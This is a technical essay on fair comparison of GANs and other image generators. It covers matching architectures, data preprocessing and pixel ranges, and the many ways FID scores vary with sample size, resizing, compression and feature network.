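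The easiest improvement is to compare methods on several shared networks. If a loss performs best on both plain and residual networks, in wide and narrow versions, the result is unlikely to depend on the loss happening to suit one network. But the networks can all share the same bias. For example, every architecture in the test by Gulrajani and colleagues descends from DCGAN. Testing two networks from different research traditions may be more informative than testing 200 variations on one.

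Matching parameter counts helps when the layouts have to differ, as with BEGAN, but it rules out little beyond the simplest explanation, that one network is bigger. R3GAN's networks for faces and CIFAR-10 have about as many parameters as StyleGAN2's but roughly three times as many layers, and between configurations C and E the FID fell by 4.6 points while total parameters rose by less than 8%. Equal counts also don't mean equal computing time, since a convolution uses the same weights at every position in the image. A single total can also hide how the parameters are divided between a GAN's two networks. For one comparison with StyleGAN-XL, Huang and colleagues matched the generators at about 84 million parameters but used a much smaller discriminator.

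Testing every combination of components gives the most information. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) paired three generators with three discriminators, using the original layout, one with skip connections and a residual one for each network. A residual discriminator clearly improved the FID, while a residual generator made the results worse, except for the FID on photographs of cars when both networks were residual. Testing the generator with only one discriminator could have missed this exception.

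Even a full grid's results depend on how each architecture is built. Huang and colleagues later found that residual networks improved their FID, while the skip connections StyleGAN2 had relied on made it slightly worse. They attribute the disagreement to the design of the residual blocks. StyleGAN2 used one block per resolution, where they use two, and it divided each block's output by $\sqrt{2}$, which disturbs the shortcut. The 2019 result therefore applies to only one kind of residual generator.

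A new loss and its network can be swapped with older ones by running the new loss on the old network and the old loss on the new one. Each combination needs its own tuning, or the old loss may fail on the new network just because of a bad learning rate. If two components conflict, as the gradient penalty and batch normalisation do, both methods can use a compatible substitute such as layer normalisation, and the original pairing can be tested in an extra run.

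If the new loss gives better results on both networks, including the one designed for the old loss, the authors can attribute the improvement to the loss and report both gains. If each loss does better on its own network, the claim should be about the combination of loss and network. If the old loss, once tuned, does as well as the new one on the new network, the improvement comes from the network. If the old loss still fails there after a serious hyperparameter search, the authors have good evidence that their loss made the network usable, but not that it produces better images on any network.

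## Why must the training data and its normalisation be the same?

Two groups can use the same loss, network, settings and data set and still train on different images. Before the images reach the discriminator, a program selects, crops, shrinks, rounds and rescales them, and papers often do not describe these steps. A GAN learns the distribution of the processed images, so the two groups' GANs may learn different distributions. Rescaling also changes the effect of some hyperparameters, so a penalty weight copied from another paper may be too strong or too weak.

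### From the file to the discriminator

Kurach and colleagues ask whether LSUN-Bedroom is always the same data set, because they could not tell from most papers exactly how the images had been enlarged or cropped. They randomly split their own copy, slightly more than 3 million bedroom photographs, into 30,588 test images and a training set. A group that makes a new random split will train on some of those test images. Even a standard split can be misreported, as in their paper, which lists 60,000 training images for CIFAR-10 instead of 50,000.

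One paper made its 128 by 128 pixel bedroom images with a TensorFlow function that crops or pads an image to the required size without shrinking it. From a 256 by 256 photograph, this function keeps the middle quarter of the area at full detail, whereas shrinking would keep the whole photograph at half the resolution. A generator trained on the crops learns to produce close-ups, and one trained on the shrunken photographs learns to produce entire rooms, but a paper using either set could describe its data as "LSUN-Bedroom, 128 by 128".

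A paper can avoid this ambiguity with a sentence or two per data set. For example, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, cropped each ImageNet photograph to its central square and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels. They cropped each celebrity face image to its central 128 by 128 pixels and shrank it to 64 by 64.

Shrinking an image by skipping pixels can cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false pattern. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between black (0) and white (255). Keeping every second pixel gives a solid black or solid white row, depending on the starting pixel. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives an even grey of 127.5, which is how the row would look from a distance.

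Kang and colleagues found that most GAN papers don't report which resizing function they used. The original code often used bilinear interpolation, which sometimes left aliasing in the training images. They cite Parmar and colleagues, who traced aliasing to the resizing functions in TensorFlow, PyTorch and OpenCV. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, already contains aliasing and noise when downloaded. Kang and colleagues recommend bicubic or Lanczos interpolation from the Python library PIL.

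A good generator trained on jagged images will produce jagged images. If the reference images were resized smoothly, its FID gets worse because it accurately reproduced the jaggedness of its training data. The real images used for scoring therefore need the same preparation as the training images.

Rounding errors are smaller. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. Software built on a popular PyTorch version of BigGAN converts the images to HDF5, a format that loads faster. Kang and colleagues found that the conversion rescales the pixel values unnecessarily and then rounds them incorrectly. NumPy, the numerical library involved, drops the fraction when it converts a number to 8 bits, so 199.9 becomes 199. Their correction for a pixel value $x_n$ between -1 and 1 is

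$$x_q = \mathrm{clip}(127.5\,x_n + 128,\; 0,\; 255)$$

where clip replaces anything outside the range with the nearest limit. Adding 127.5 would simply reverse the rescaling, and the extra 0.5 makes NumPy round to the nearest whole number instead of down. Without it, values with random fractions lose half a brightness level on average. No pixel is off by more than one level in 255, so this probably matters much less than a different crop.

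StyleGAN2's published FID on CIFAR-10 is 6.96, but StudioGAN got 3.69, a difference that Kang and colleagues attribute to data preparation. The difference also affects how much adaptive augmentation, which randomly alters the images given to StyleGAN2's discriminator, appears to help. Augmentation improves the published score by 4.54 points, from 6.96 to 2.42, but StudioGAN's score by only 1.38, from 3.69 to 2.31. Other differences between the set-ups may contribute, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the images were prepared.

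### What the pixel range does to a gradient penalty

In the last step, the program usually maps the values 0 to 255 onto the range from -1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. The choice of range loses no information, but it changes the distance between images. This affects a gradient penalty, which depends on how much the discriminator's output changes per unit of distance.

Let $x$ be an image with pixel values from -1 to 1, and let $u = (x+1)/2$ be the same image on the range from 0 to 1. Any two images are half as far apart in the new range. A discriminator $D$ for the old range corresponds to $\tilde D(u) = D(2u-1)$ for the new one, which gives every picture the same output as before. By the chain rule,

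$$\nabla_u \tilde D(u) = 2\,\nabla_x D(x)$$

The output changes by the same amount over half the distance, so the slope doubles. For the $R_1$ penalty, which R3GAN and StyleGAN2 use, this means

$$\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla_u \tilde D\rVert^2 = 4\cdot\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla_x D\rVert^2$$

With an unchanged weight $\gamma$, the penalty is four times as strong. Dividing $\gamma$ by four restores the original penalty.

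The WGAN-GP penalty also changes its target:

$$\lambda\big(\lVert\nabla_u \tilde D\rVert - 1\big)^2 = 4\lambda\big(\lVert\nabla_x D\rVert - \tfrac12\big)^2$$

Measured in the old range, it now pulls the slope toward ½ instead of 1. These are the penalties with the usual weight of 10:

| Slope measured in the old range | Penalty, pixels from -1 to 1 | Penalty, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
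| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 |

To get exactly the old penalty on the new range, one would use a target of 2 and a weight of 2.5.

There is no error in using a target of 1 with either range. Gulrajani and colleagues chose it because the best critic has a slope of 1 along lines between paired real and generated images, and this holds in whatever units the program measures distance. The Wasserstein loss is also proportional to the critic's output, so the critic can adapt by halving its outputs. Substituting $\tilde D(u) = \tfrac12 D'(x)$ into the full critic loss gives

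$$\tfrac12\Big[\mathbb{E}_z[D'(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_x[D'(x)] + 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla_x D'\rVert-1)^2\big]\Big]$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generated image in the old range. Apart from the factor of ½ in front, which has little effect with the Adam optimiser, this is the old loss with twice the penalty weight. So WGAN-GP with $\lambda = 10$ on pixels from 0 to 1 corresponds to $\lambda = 20$ on pixels from -1 to 1. The same approach doesn't work for the non-saturating loss, because halving the raw output moves the discriminator's predicted probabilities towards 0.5.

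A rule of thumb from Adler and Lunz (2018), in *Banach Wasserstein GAN*, leads to the same factor of two. They imagine a generator that produces only zeros and a critic of the form $c\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the image as a vector. If real images are distributed symmetrically around zero, minimising the loss with a target slope of 1 gives

$$c = 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert}{2\lambda}$$

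Longer image vectors push the slope further above its target, so Adler and Lunz suggest a penalty weight about equal to the average length, which is 27 for CIFAR-10. They say this agrees reasonably well with the usual weight of 10, but the formula gives a slope of 2.35 with a weight of 10, and 1.5 even with a weight of 27. Halving every pixel value would halve the average length, which would reduce the suggested weight to 13.5.

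The target slope also varies. According to Adler and Lunz, most work after WGAN-GP kept it at 1, but Progressive GAN, which gradually enlarges its images during training, used 750. A paper that reports only "gradient penalty, weight 10" therefore leaves out the target and the pixel range, which readers need to interpret that weight.

The effect of spectral normalisation also depends on the pixel range. It limits the discriminator's slope to 1, so halving the distance between two images halves the largest possible difference between their outputs. Lin and colleagues also proved that, in a network without bias terms, spectral normalisation limits the gradient for each layer's weights to at most the length of the image vector. An MNIST digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones has a length of 10 on the range from 0 to 1, where black pixels are 0, and 28 on the range from -1 to 1, where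 black pixels are -1. The upper limit therefore changes by a factor of 2.8, though the actual gradients may change less.

### Effects without a penalty

Without a penalty or normalisation, the discriminator's first layer could cancel out the change of range. If a unit computes $w\cdot x + b$ on the old range, it can compute the same number on the new one:

$$w\cdot x + b = 2w\cdot u + \Big(b - \sum_i w_i\Big)$$

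The network can therefore represent the same functions with either range, but training may reach different ones. The common initialisation scheme that Lin and colleagues discuss assumes inputs with a variance of 1, and halving the pixel values cuts their variance to a quarter. The first layer's weights must also become twice as large to compute the same function. With Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, that could take about twice as many steps at the same learning rate.

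Convolutional layers usually pad the image with zeros, which prevents an exact cancellation at the edges because zero means mid-grey on the range from -1 to 1 but black on the range from 0 to 1. A black border is easy to miss around a handwritten digit but may look like a real edge around a photograph.

The generator's last layer has to fit the range as well. Generators usually end in tanh for pixels from -1 to 1 and in the sigmoid $\sigma$ for pixels from 0 to 1. If someone rescales the training data to the range from 0 to 1 but keeps tanh, the generator can produce negative pixels, which the discriminator can use to tell generated images from real ones. Switching to the sigmoid fixes this but is not entirely neutral, because $\tanh(a) = 2\sigma(2a) - 1$, so the sigmoid's inputs must be twice as large as tanh's to give the same picture.

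### Different papers, different ranges

Lin and colleagues scaled MNIST to the range from 0 to 1 and their other four data sets to the range from -1 to 1. They matched the generators to these ranges, with a sigmoid for MNIST and tanh for CIFAR-10, STL-10 and celebrity faces. But when they measured gradient size, the runs without spectral normalisation used a penalty weight of 10 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. By the calculation above, the penalty on MNIST was as strong as one with a weight of 20 on the range from -1 to 1. They compare runs with and without spectral normalisation on the same data, so this doesn't weaken their conclusion, but it would matter to somebody who copied the MNIST settings and changed only the range.

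Normalisation is harder to choose for medical images because their brightness has no fixed maximum. *Missing MRI Pulse Sequence Synthesis using Multi-Modal Generative Adversarial Network* (2019) describes brain scans in which diseased tissue produced a few extremely bright points. Scaling each scan by its minimum and maximum squeezed nearly all other values close to zero. For example, if healthy tissue reaches 200 and one point reaches 4,000, the healthy tissue ends up between 0 and 0.05. The paper therefore divides each scan by its mean brightness, which a few extreme points hardly affect.

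*Evaluating the Impact of Intensity Normalization on MR Image Synthesis* (2018) compares several schemes for normalising brightness in programs that generate magnetic resonance images. Normalising improved the results substantially, especially for a deep neural network, but the choice of scheme made no statistically significant difference. All the scans came from healthy people and one scanner, so the differences between schemes could be larger on more varied data.

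GAN experiments that change only the pixel range seem to be rare. The closest is a test by Kurach and colleagues, who changed the output function and pixel range together as one of several residual-network details and found that the change did no harm. They ran that test without a gradient penalty, so it provides little evidence about the penalties that the calculation shows to be most sensitive. Their main comparison of architectures may also include a change of range, because the SNDCGAN generator ends in tanh and the ResNet19 generator in a sigmoid.

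Other experiments change more than the range. In *Adaptive Input-image Normalization for Solving the Mode Collapse Problem*, Saad, Rehmani and O'Reilly (2023) trained two GANs on chest X-rays with and without a contrast adjustment. The adjustment divides each X-ray into windows, evens out the brightness values within each one, and blends the windows back together. Both GANs produced more varied images with the adjustment, and a classifier trained with the added synthetic X-rays did better.

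This is useful evidence that preparation matters, but it doesn't test pixel range, because the adjustment changes the pictures themselves. The adjusted data also had more chances to produce the better result, because Saad and colleagues considered three window sizes and six contrast limits, which allow 18 versions, while the original X-rays have only one.

*DC-Art-GAN* (Gandikota and Brown, 2022) recommends normalising each image by its own statistics instead of those of the whole data set. It reports that this corrected the saturated colours in its generated animal faces, but the only evidence it gives is sample pictures. Normalising each image separately also removes differences in overall brightness and contrast between photographs, so the generator has a different distribution to learn. Those differences cannot be restored without each image's original statistics, whereas a change from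 one fixed range to another can be undone.

### Scoring the same pictures on two ranges

The pixel range can also affect a score even when the generated images stay the same. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tested this on counterfactual examples, which are altered images that make a classifier change its answer. The paper scored the counterfactuals that three methods had produced from MNIST digits, once on the range from -0.5 to 0.5 and once from 0 to 1. The gradient method (GB) makes small changes to the pixels, the guided method (GL) also uses an autoencoder, and the generative method (GEN) creates the altered image with an invertible network.

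| Score | Range | GB | GL | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original (lower is better) | either | 16.07 | 42.76 | 99.17 |
| FID with a digit classifier (lower is better) | -0.5 to 0.5 | 50.23 | 308.43 | 90.73 |
| | 0 to 1 | 24.92 | 173.82 | 37.89 |
| IM2, times 100 (lower is better) | -0.5 to 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| | 0 to 1 | 2.46 | 1.94 | 1.47 |
| Agreement of a second classifier (higher is better) | -0.5 to 0.5 | 73.38% | 37.71% | 93.13% |
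| | 0 to 1 | 48.25% | 38.53% | 91.92% |

The best method on each score is the same for both ranges, including on a fifth score, IM1. But comparing scores across ranges can give the wrong ranking. If one paper reported GL's IM2 on the first range (0.53) and another reported GEN's on the second (1.47), GL would seem better, although GEN has the better IM2 on both ranges. FID can mislead in the same way. GEN's 37.89 on the second range is better than GB's 50.23 on the first, but GB has the better FID when both use the same range.

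Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that this mistake can happen with real papers. Two earlier publications report IM2 scores that differ by about a factor of ten. One normalised its data to the range -0.5 to 0.5 and the other to 0 to 1, which Hvilshøj and colleagues believe explains part of the difference.

IM2 depends on the pixel range because it divides the difference between two autoencoders' reconstructions of an image by the sum of the image's absolute pixel values. For the digit with 100 white pixels, that sum is 392 on the range from -0.5 to 0.5, where every black or white pixel counts as 0.5, but 100 on the range from 0 to 1. The smaller divisor alone makes IM2 about four times as large, which accounts for most of the increase for GB and GL and around half of it for GEN.

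Both ranges are one unit wide, so the test shifts the pixel values without changing distances, and it can't show the fourfold effect on a gradient penalty. Hvilshøj and colleagues also trained new scoring networks for each range, and part of the change in FID may come from those networks. They did not retrain the methods that made the pictures, so the test doesn't measure whether a GAN would learn better on one range than on the other.

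### Can a real-to-real score correct for different data?

If two models need different data, one might try to correct their scores afterwards. Demirel, Fumero and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MorphGen* with two models that generate microscope images of cells after a genetic treatment. MorphGen is a diffusion model and CellFlux uses a related technique called flow matching. Neither is a GAN, but the same problem arises with GANs.

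MorphGen produces images of 512 by 512 pixels for four types of cell. CellFlux produces crops of 96 by 96 pixels, centred on the nucleus, for one type, and its training images had a correction for uneven lighting. To compare them, Demirel and colleagues used a relative FID:

$$\text{relative FID} = \frac{\mathrm{FID}(\text{generated},\ \text{real})}{\mathrm{FID}(\text{real}_A,\ \text{real}_B)}$$

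The denominator of relative FID is the FID between two separate groups of real images. It is above zero because the groups contain different cells and because FID is biased upward in small samples. A relative FID of 1 is supposed to mean that generated images differ from real ones no more than real ones differ from each other. Demirel and colleagues also ran a matched evaluation, comparing crops from MorphGen's images with the real images from CellFlux's evaluation.

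| Model | Real images from | Generated-to-real FID | Real-to-real FID | Relative FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphGen | its own pipeline | 205.5 | 144.7 | 1.42 |
| CellFlux | its own pipeline | 168.8 | 80.7 | 2.09 |
| MorphGen | CellFlux's pipeline | 183.0 | 80.7 | 2.26 |

MorphGen is clearly ahead when each model uses its own pipeline (1.42 against 2.09), but behind when both use the same real images (2.26 against 2.09). Demirel and colleagues call the second result "on par", but the gap of about 8% is much larger than the confidence intervals over three seeds (±0.025 and ±0.021).

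Dividing by the real-to-real FID does not remove the effect of the pipeline. MorphGen's relative FID rises from 1.42 in one evaluation to 2.26 in the other because the real-to-real FID falls by 44%, while the generated-to-real FID falls by only 11%.

Suppose two generators are equally good because each adds 20 points to the real-to-real FID of its data. If that FID is 100 for one data set and 20 for the other, the relative FIDs are 120/100 = 1.2 and 40/20 = 2. The first generator looks much better only because its real images vary more or its sample is smaller. Subtracting the real-to-real FID instead of dividing by it would solve the problem in this example, but not for the actual scores. MorphGen's excess over the real-to-real FID is 60.7 points on its own pipeline and 102.3 on the other, while CellFlux's is 88.1, so which model ranks higher still depends on the pipeline.

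The matched evaluation isn't entirely fair either. Demirel and colleagues note that MorphGen never trained on images with CellFlux's lighting correction, so some of its 2.26 may reflect the different lighting rather than worse cells. They still call relative FID a "fair basis for cross-pipeline comparison", but their own numbers contradict this. Relative FID is more useful for comparing one model's results across different kinds of image, because it gives a rough idea of which kinds are hard. Even then, small samples can mislead. With 16 images per group, MorphGen's generated-to-real FID for one treatment was 112.55 and the real-to-real FID was 119.61, which would mean the generated images were more realistic than real ones.

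Scoring models against the same real images does not remove differences in their training data. The MorphGen paper's main comparison is with MorphoDiff, another diffusion model. Demirel and colleagues matched MorphoDiff's evaluation by generating only the cell type it supports and converting the images to its colour format. MorphGen's FID was 50.2 and MorphoDiff's was 78. But MorphGen had trained on all four cell types and every treatment, and MorphoDiff on one cell type and only the treatments with annotations. MorphGen's new alignment loss improved its own FID from 56.87 to 50.2, so it accounts for 6.67 of the 27.8 points between the two models. The extra training data may account for some of the rest, along with the different network and the separate handling of each colour channel.

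To find out whether MorphGen or CellFlux is better, researchers would have to train both on the same prepared images. If MorphGen needs full-size images, they could also train both on those, provided CellFlux can handle them.

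## Do two papers that report FID measure the same thing?

Two papers' FIDs are comparable only if both were computed in the same way, and often they were not. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) scored one trained StyleGAN2 generator of faces in several ways. Its FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Using a different copy of the Inception network lowered the second score to 3.69. So even when two groups match their architectures, data and hyperparameters, a difference in FID may come from the scoring. A shared scoring procedure can still rank two GANs wrongly, because FID measures only some of the differences between real and generated images.

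### How the program draws the samples

A trained generator can produce different images depending on where its batch-normalisation layers get their mean and variance at sampling time. Kang and colleagues tested three sources for these statistics with one trained BigGAN on ImageNet:

| Statistics | Source | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | a running average from training | 10.23 | 100.69 |
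| Batch statistics | the current batch of generated images | 10.86 | 87.62 |
| Standing statistics | many earlier batches of generated images | 8.54 | 98.51 |

The FIDs span 2.32 points, although the weights are the same in every row. That is more than the 2.07 points by which consistency regularisation beat the copied BigGAN baseline on ImageNet. The moving average has the highest Inception Score but not the lowest FID. With batch statistics, each image depends on the others in its batch, so the score also changes with the batch size. Kang and colleagues recommend standing statistics for every generator with batch normalisation.

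Truncation, another choice at sampling time, keeps the generator's random inputs close to their average, which gives cleaner but less varied images. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared truncated and untruncated samples from one StyleGAN2 face generator, with 5,000 images in each set. The FID between two untruncated sets was 5.97. It rose to 6.97 with mild truncation and to 57.89 with strong truncation. Meanwhile, precision, the share of images that resemble the comparison set, improved from 0.817 to 0.963. If a paper prints truncated samples next to an FID computed without truncation, the pictures and the score come from different distributions.

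### How many images

The 5.97 may look odd, because both untruncated sets came from the same generator with the same settings, and the true distance between them is zero. It arises because the sets are finite. On CIFAR-10, Chen found an FID of 24.3 between two sets of 2,000 real photographs and 1.99 between two sets of 25,000. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the same effect with two StyleGAN2 generators:

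| Real + generated images | Faces | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 + 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| all + 50,000 | 5.14 | 7.83 |

Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation was never above 0.13, so these differences are not luck.

To see where the bias comes from, suppose the program knows the real mean $m_r$ exactly and estimates the generator's mean from $N$ images. The estimate $\hat m_g$ is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but squaring the difference turns both kinds of error into extra distance:

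$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat m_g - m_r\rVert^2 = \lVert m_g - m_r\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C_g)}{N}$$

The covariance part of FID adds more upward bias, because it subtracts a square root, and errors in the covariance make that root too small on average. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, used a Taylor expansion to show that the total has the form

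$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] = \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N} + O(1/N^2)$$

The CIFAR-10 scores follow this pattern closely. With 12.5 times as many photographs, the FID was 12.2 times lower.

If $K$ were the same for every generator, a shared sample size would solve the problem. But $K$ depends on the generator. In the first formula, $\mathrm{Tr}(C_g)$ is the total variance of the generated features, so that part of the bias is larger for a generator with more varied images. In an invented example, generator A has a true FID of 10 and $K = 30{,}000$, while B has a true FID of 9.5 and $K = 60{,}000$:

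| Generated images | A | B | Lower FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.0 | 15.5 | A |
| 50,000 | 10.6 | 10.7 | A |
| 100,000 | 10.3 | 10.1 | B |

Generator B has a better true FID than the other generator but a worse one when measured on the usual 50,000 images, even though the procedure is identical for both. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two real DCGANs that had the same architecture and differed only in their training runs.

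They conclude that nobody should compare generators by FID at a fixed sample size. This is too strict when the gap between scores is large. If the bias is proportional to $1/N$, the StyleGAN2 scores above imply a bias of about 0.8 points for faces and 1.0 for cats at 50,000 images of each kind. At that size, differences in bias could easily reverse a gap of 0.1 points but could hardly reverse a gap of five points.

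For closer comparisons, Chong and Forsyth propose estimating $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. They generate 50,000 images, compute 15 FIDs on subsets of 5,000 to 50,000, fit a straight line to FID against $1/N$, where $N$ is the subset size, and take the line's value at $1/N = 0$. When they used the same method to predict the FID at 100,000 images, the predictions were close to the measured values. The method corrects only for the number of generated images and treats the real ones as fixed, so two papers with different reference sets would still get different values of $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$.

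Some papers still use smaller samples. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 samples to score diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They say that 50,000 is the standard and that using fewer inflates FID. They used the same sample size for all their models, but their average CIFAR-10 FID of 4.79 isn't comparable with a 50,000-image score from another paper.

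### Which real images

Kurach and colleagues found three procedures in use:

- 50,000 training images against 50,000 generated images
- 10,000 test images against 5,000 generated images, with a custom implementation of FID
- 10,000 test images against 10,000 generated images

They report that these differences change the FID by more than 10% in some cases. The percentage can be much larger for better GANs, because the bias adds points to the score instead of multiplying it. Using 10,000 images of each kind instead of 50,000 raised the FID of the StyleGAN2 face generator by 3.01 points, which is 57% of its FID of 5.30 but would be 10% of an FID of 30.

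Kurach and colleagues argue for computing FID against test images. This gives little protection against memorisation, the usual reason for holding data back. A generator that only copied its training images would have an FID close to zero against them, but on CIFAR-10 it would still score about 5.19 against the test images, because that is the FID of the real training images. This is far better than the 23.57 of the residual network with spectral normalisation in the same study.

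Test sets also tend to be small, which increases the bias. For celebrity faces, Kurach and colleagues had 3,000 test images, and the real training images had an FID of 12.6 against them. A perfect generator would presumably score about the same. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use training images instead and call this standard practice, and Kang and colleagues also use them. Either choice can support a fair comparison if it is the same for both methods, but Kang and colleagues found that many GAN papers do not say which part of the data set they used.

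### Resizing and saving

Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the scoring program has to resize almost every image. Shrinking can cause aliasing here, as it does in training images. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) point out in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that PIL prevents aliasing by averaging over a wider area the more it shrinks an image, but that the resizing functions in the common TensorFlow and PyTorch programs for FID do not adjust the area.

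To measure the effect, they shrank face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several functions and compared each version with the same photographs shrunk by PIL's bicubic function. They then scored a StyleGAN2 generator, first resizing the real images with PIL bicubic and the generated ones with another function, and then resizing both with the same function.

| Function | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, PIL bicubic for real images | StyleGAN2, same function for both |
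|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column of scores would be all zeros if the resizing functions were equivalent. A group can create the mismatch in the next column by accident if it downloads precomputed statistics for the real images and resizes its own samples with different software. Using the same function for both sets removes most of the difference on these faces, but not on every data set. On MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art, the FID with matching functions was still 65.32 for PIL bicubic and 55.09 for the nearest-pixel method.

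The crudest function gives the lowest FID in the last column, so a low score doesn't show that a resizing function is better. Parmar and colleagues suggest that proper resizing keeps more detail and so makes FID more sensitive to errors. They saw a similar pattern when they changed how the training images were resized. StyleGAN2 scored 4.82 when trained on faces shrunk by the nearest-pixel method and 6.21 with PIL bicubic, averaged over three runs each. Apparently they scored each model against its own version of the data. If so, the lower FID only means that the damaged photographs were easier to imitate.

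The file format can matter even more. JPEG files save space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Parmar and colleagues saved real 256 by 256 pixel face photographs at PIL's default JPEG quality of 75. The FID between these files and the uncompressed originals was about 21, roughly seven times StyleGAN2's score on faces. Rounding to 8 bits changed the FID by less than 0.01.

Compressing generated images can also improve their FID. A StyleGAN2 generator trained on JPEG photographs of churches had an FID of 4.00 when its images were uncompressed, which fell to 3.48 when the same images were saved as JPEGs of quality 87. The generator had apparently learned some of the traces that JPEG compression leaves, and compressing its images added more of them. Authors could therefore report a 13% improvement without changing the generator.

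The choice of resizing function can also change which model gets the best FID. Parmar and colleagues found this when they scored several StyleGAN2 models trained on 2,000 faces with different ways of altering the training images. They released Clean-FID, a program that resizes every image with PIL's bicubic function.

Kang and colleagues agree that the program should use PIL, but prefer its bilinear function for Inception. They argue that the right function depends on the network that extracts the features, and they chose it by testing how well each network classified resized ImageNet photographs. Their results only weakly support bilinear for Inception. Bilinear resizing gave 72.03% accuracy against 71.84% for bicubic when the photographs started at 128 pixels, and 78.48% against 78.44% at 512 pixels. At 256 pixels, bicubic did better, with 78.26% against 78.11%. They also assume that the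 best function for classification is the best one for FID.

For most comparisons, the choice of resizing filter hardly matters as long as the real and generated images are resized the same way. In the StyleGAN2 scores above, switching from PIL bicubic to PIL bilinear for both sets changed the FID by 0.01, but switching for the generated images alone changed it by 1.05.

### Which copy of Inception

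TensorFlow and PyTorch each provide a version of Inception, but with different weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the PyTorch version lowered StyleGAN2's FID from 5.30 to 3.69 on faces and from 8.25 to 6.64 on cats. Both scores fell by 1.61, so the order of these two models stayed the same. But a group that scored its new method with the PyTorch version and copied a baseline from the TensorFlow version would get an apparent improvement of that size even if its method were no better than the baseline. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend the official TensorFlow weights for comparable scores.

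### When a shared procedure still gives the wrong answer

Most of the problems so far make FID inconsistent, so the same generator gets different scores from different programs. A shared procedure fixes this, but it doesn't fix finite-sample bias, which can reverse a close ranking even when both methods use the same number of images. A metric can also be invalid for a comparison, meaning it gives the worse images the better score even when everyone follows the same procedure.

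Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute some invalid FID results to Inception's training on ImageNet. A single linear layer turns the features used for FID into the network's scores for the ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no class for human faces, so Inception often gives a portrait its highest scores for classes such as seat belt, bow tie or graduation cap. The researchers mapped which parts of a generated portrait affect FID most and found that they were typically outside the face.

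They then tried to lower FID without changing the generator. First, they selected generated images so that each class was Inception's top prediction as often as it was for the real images. For example, both sets had the same number of images classified as "bow tie". This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70 on faces and by 8% to 11% on four other data sets.

In a stronger test, they generated 250,000 faces and weighted them to make the FID as low as possible. Drawing 50,000 images according to these weights lowered the FID by 66%, to 1.78. On the other data sets, it fell by 42% to 72%. The selected images looked much like the rest, although an improvement of this size should be obvious to the eye. Images with obvious flaws were about equally common among those with high and low weights.

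Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated the same distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. This CLIP-based distance fell by only 4.3% on faces, so most of the improvement in FID was specific to features from ImageNet classifiers. KID uses the same features as FID and fell by 87.5%, so switching to it would not have helped.

The usual agreement between FID and KID is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Although their rank correlations are about 0.99, the two metrics can also disagree about which models are best. Among the models Kurach and colleagues trained on celebrity faces, only two of the five best by FID were also among the five best by KID.

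The weighted selection was a deliberate attack on FID, but something similar can happen by accident when a GAN's discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet, as Projected FastGAN's does. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces, at settings where the two had similar FIDs and similar variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were distorted much more often, and its distance measured with CLIP features was clearly worse. An earlier study by the developers of Projected GANs had also found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. The pretrained discriminator probably led the generator to reproduce features that Inception also responds to.

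Both GANs were scored the same way, so standardising FID further would not have prevented the error. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking such results with features from a network not trained on ImageNet classes. They still consider FID reliable for following one training run, and say that when hyperparameter tuning improves FID, the images generally do get better. The risk of error is greatest when the architectures or training set-ups differ a lot. Matched comparisons therefore have a second advantage, since two similar GANs are less likely to differ in how closely they imitate ImageNet classes.

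### What FID missed in tests from August 2026

FID also uses only the mean and covariance of the features, a limitation that would remain whichever ones were chosen. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and used a program to adjust their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for other real photographs from ImageNet.

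The FID of 58.6 is mostly finite-sample bias, since 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. The program had also fitted the noise to the photographs used for scoring, an advantage the other real photographs did not have. The experiment shows that a good FID does not guarantee recognisable images, but it doesn't show that GANs produce unrecognisable images with good FIDs in normal training.

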